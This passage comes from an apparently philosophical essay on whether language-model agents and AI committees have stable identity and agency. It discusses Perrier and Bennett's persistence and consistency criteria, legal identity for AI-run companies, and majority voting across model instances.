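- **Persistence.** It remains the same agent across separate runs. (This is narrower than persistence in general.)
- **Consistency.** Its actions and our descriptions of it don't contradict each other.

The trouble comes from the models, which are stateless and interact with the world only through text. Their outputs are partly random, and a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. According to Perrier and Bennett, a scaffold can hide these weaknesses without removing them. A stored memory is just more text in the input, and the model may misread or contradict it. Two agents can also share a model and draw on overlapping memories, which makes it unclear where one ends and the other begins.

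If this is right, it may be a mistake to ask whether an AI committee has survived a pause, because there was no stable agent before the pause either. Perrier and Bennett anticipate the objection that human beings and companies vary too. They answer that a human being persists however we describe her and that reliable legal practices keep a company in existence, but that nothing comparable supports an agent made from a language model.

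But their point about companies suggests a solution. If legal practices can give a company a stable identity, they could presumably do the same for a company run by AI systems, as Arbel and colleagues propose. Zhao and Zhao's identity records and epoch numbers serve a similar purpose in software. Neither approach requires the model to remember anything between calls. Perrier and Bennett could reply that these arrangements identify only the outer structure, and that the agent inside may behave quite differently from one day to the next.

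Unpredictable behaviour is a weaker reason to deny identity than Perrier and Bennett suggest, at least for groups. The human loan committee's verdicts can also vary with who attends, yet it remains the same committee. If its decisions became so erratic that no outsider could make sense of them, it would stop looking like an agent. Perrier and Bennett say that how far the weaknesses of models undermine agency is largely an empirical question, and they recommend measuring it before, during and after an agent's use.

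A group may also be more consistent than its members. If each of five instances reached its usual verdict nine times in ten, independently of the others, a majority would reach that verdict about 99 times in 100. Instances of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, so their majority would reach it less often. This gives the town a reason to keep buying each member from a different supplier.
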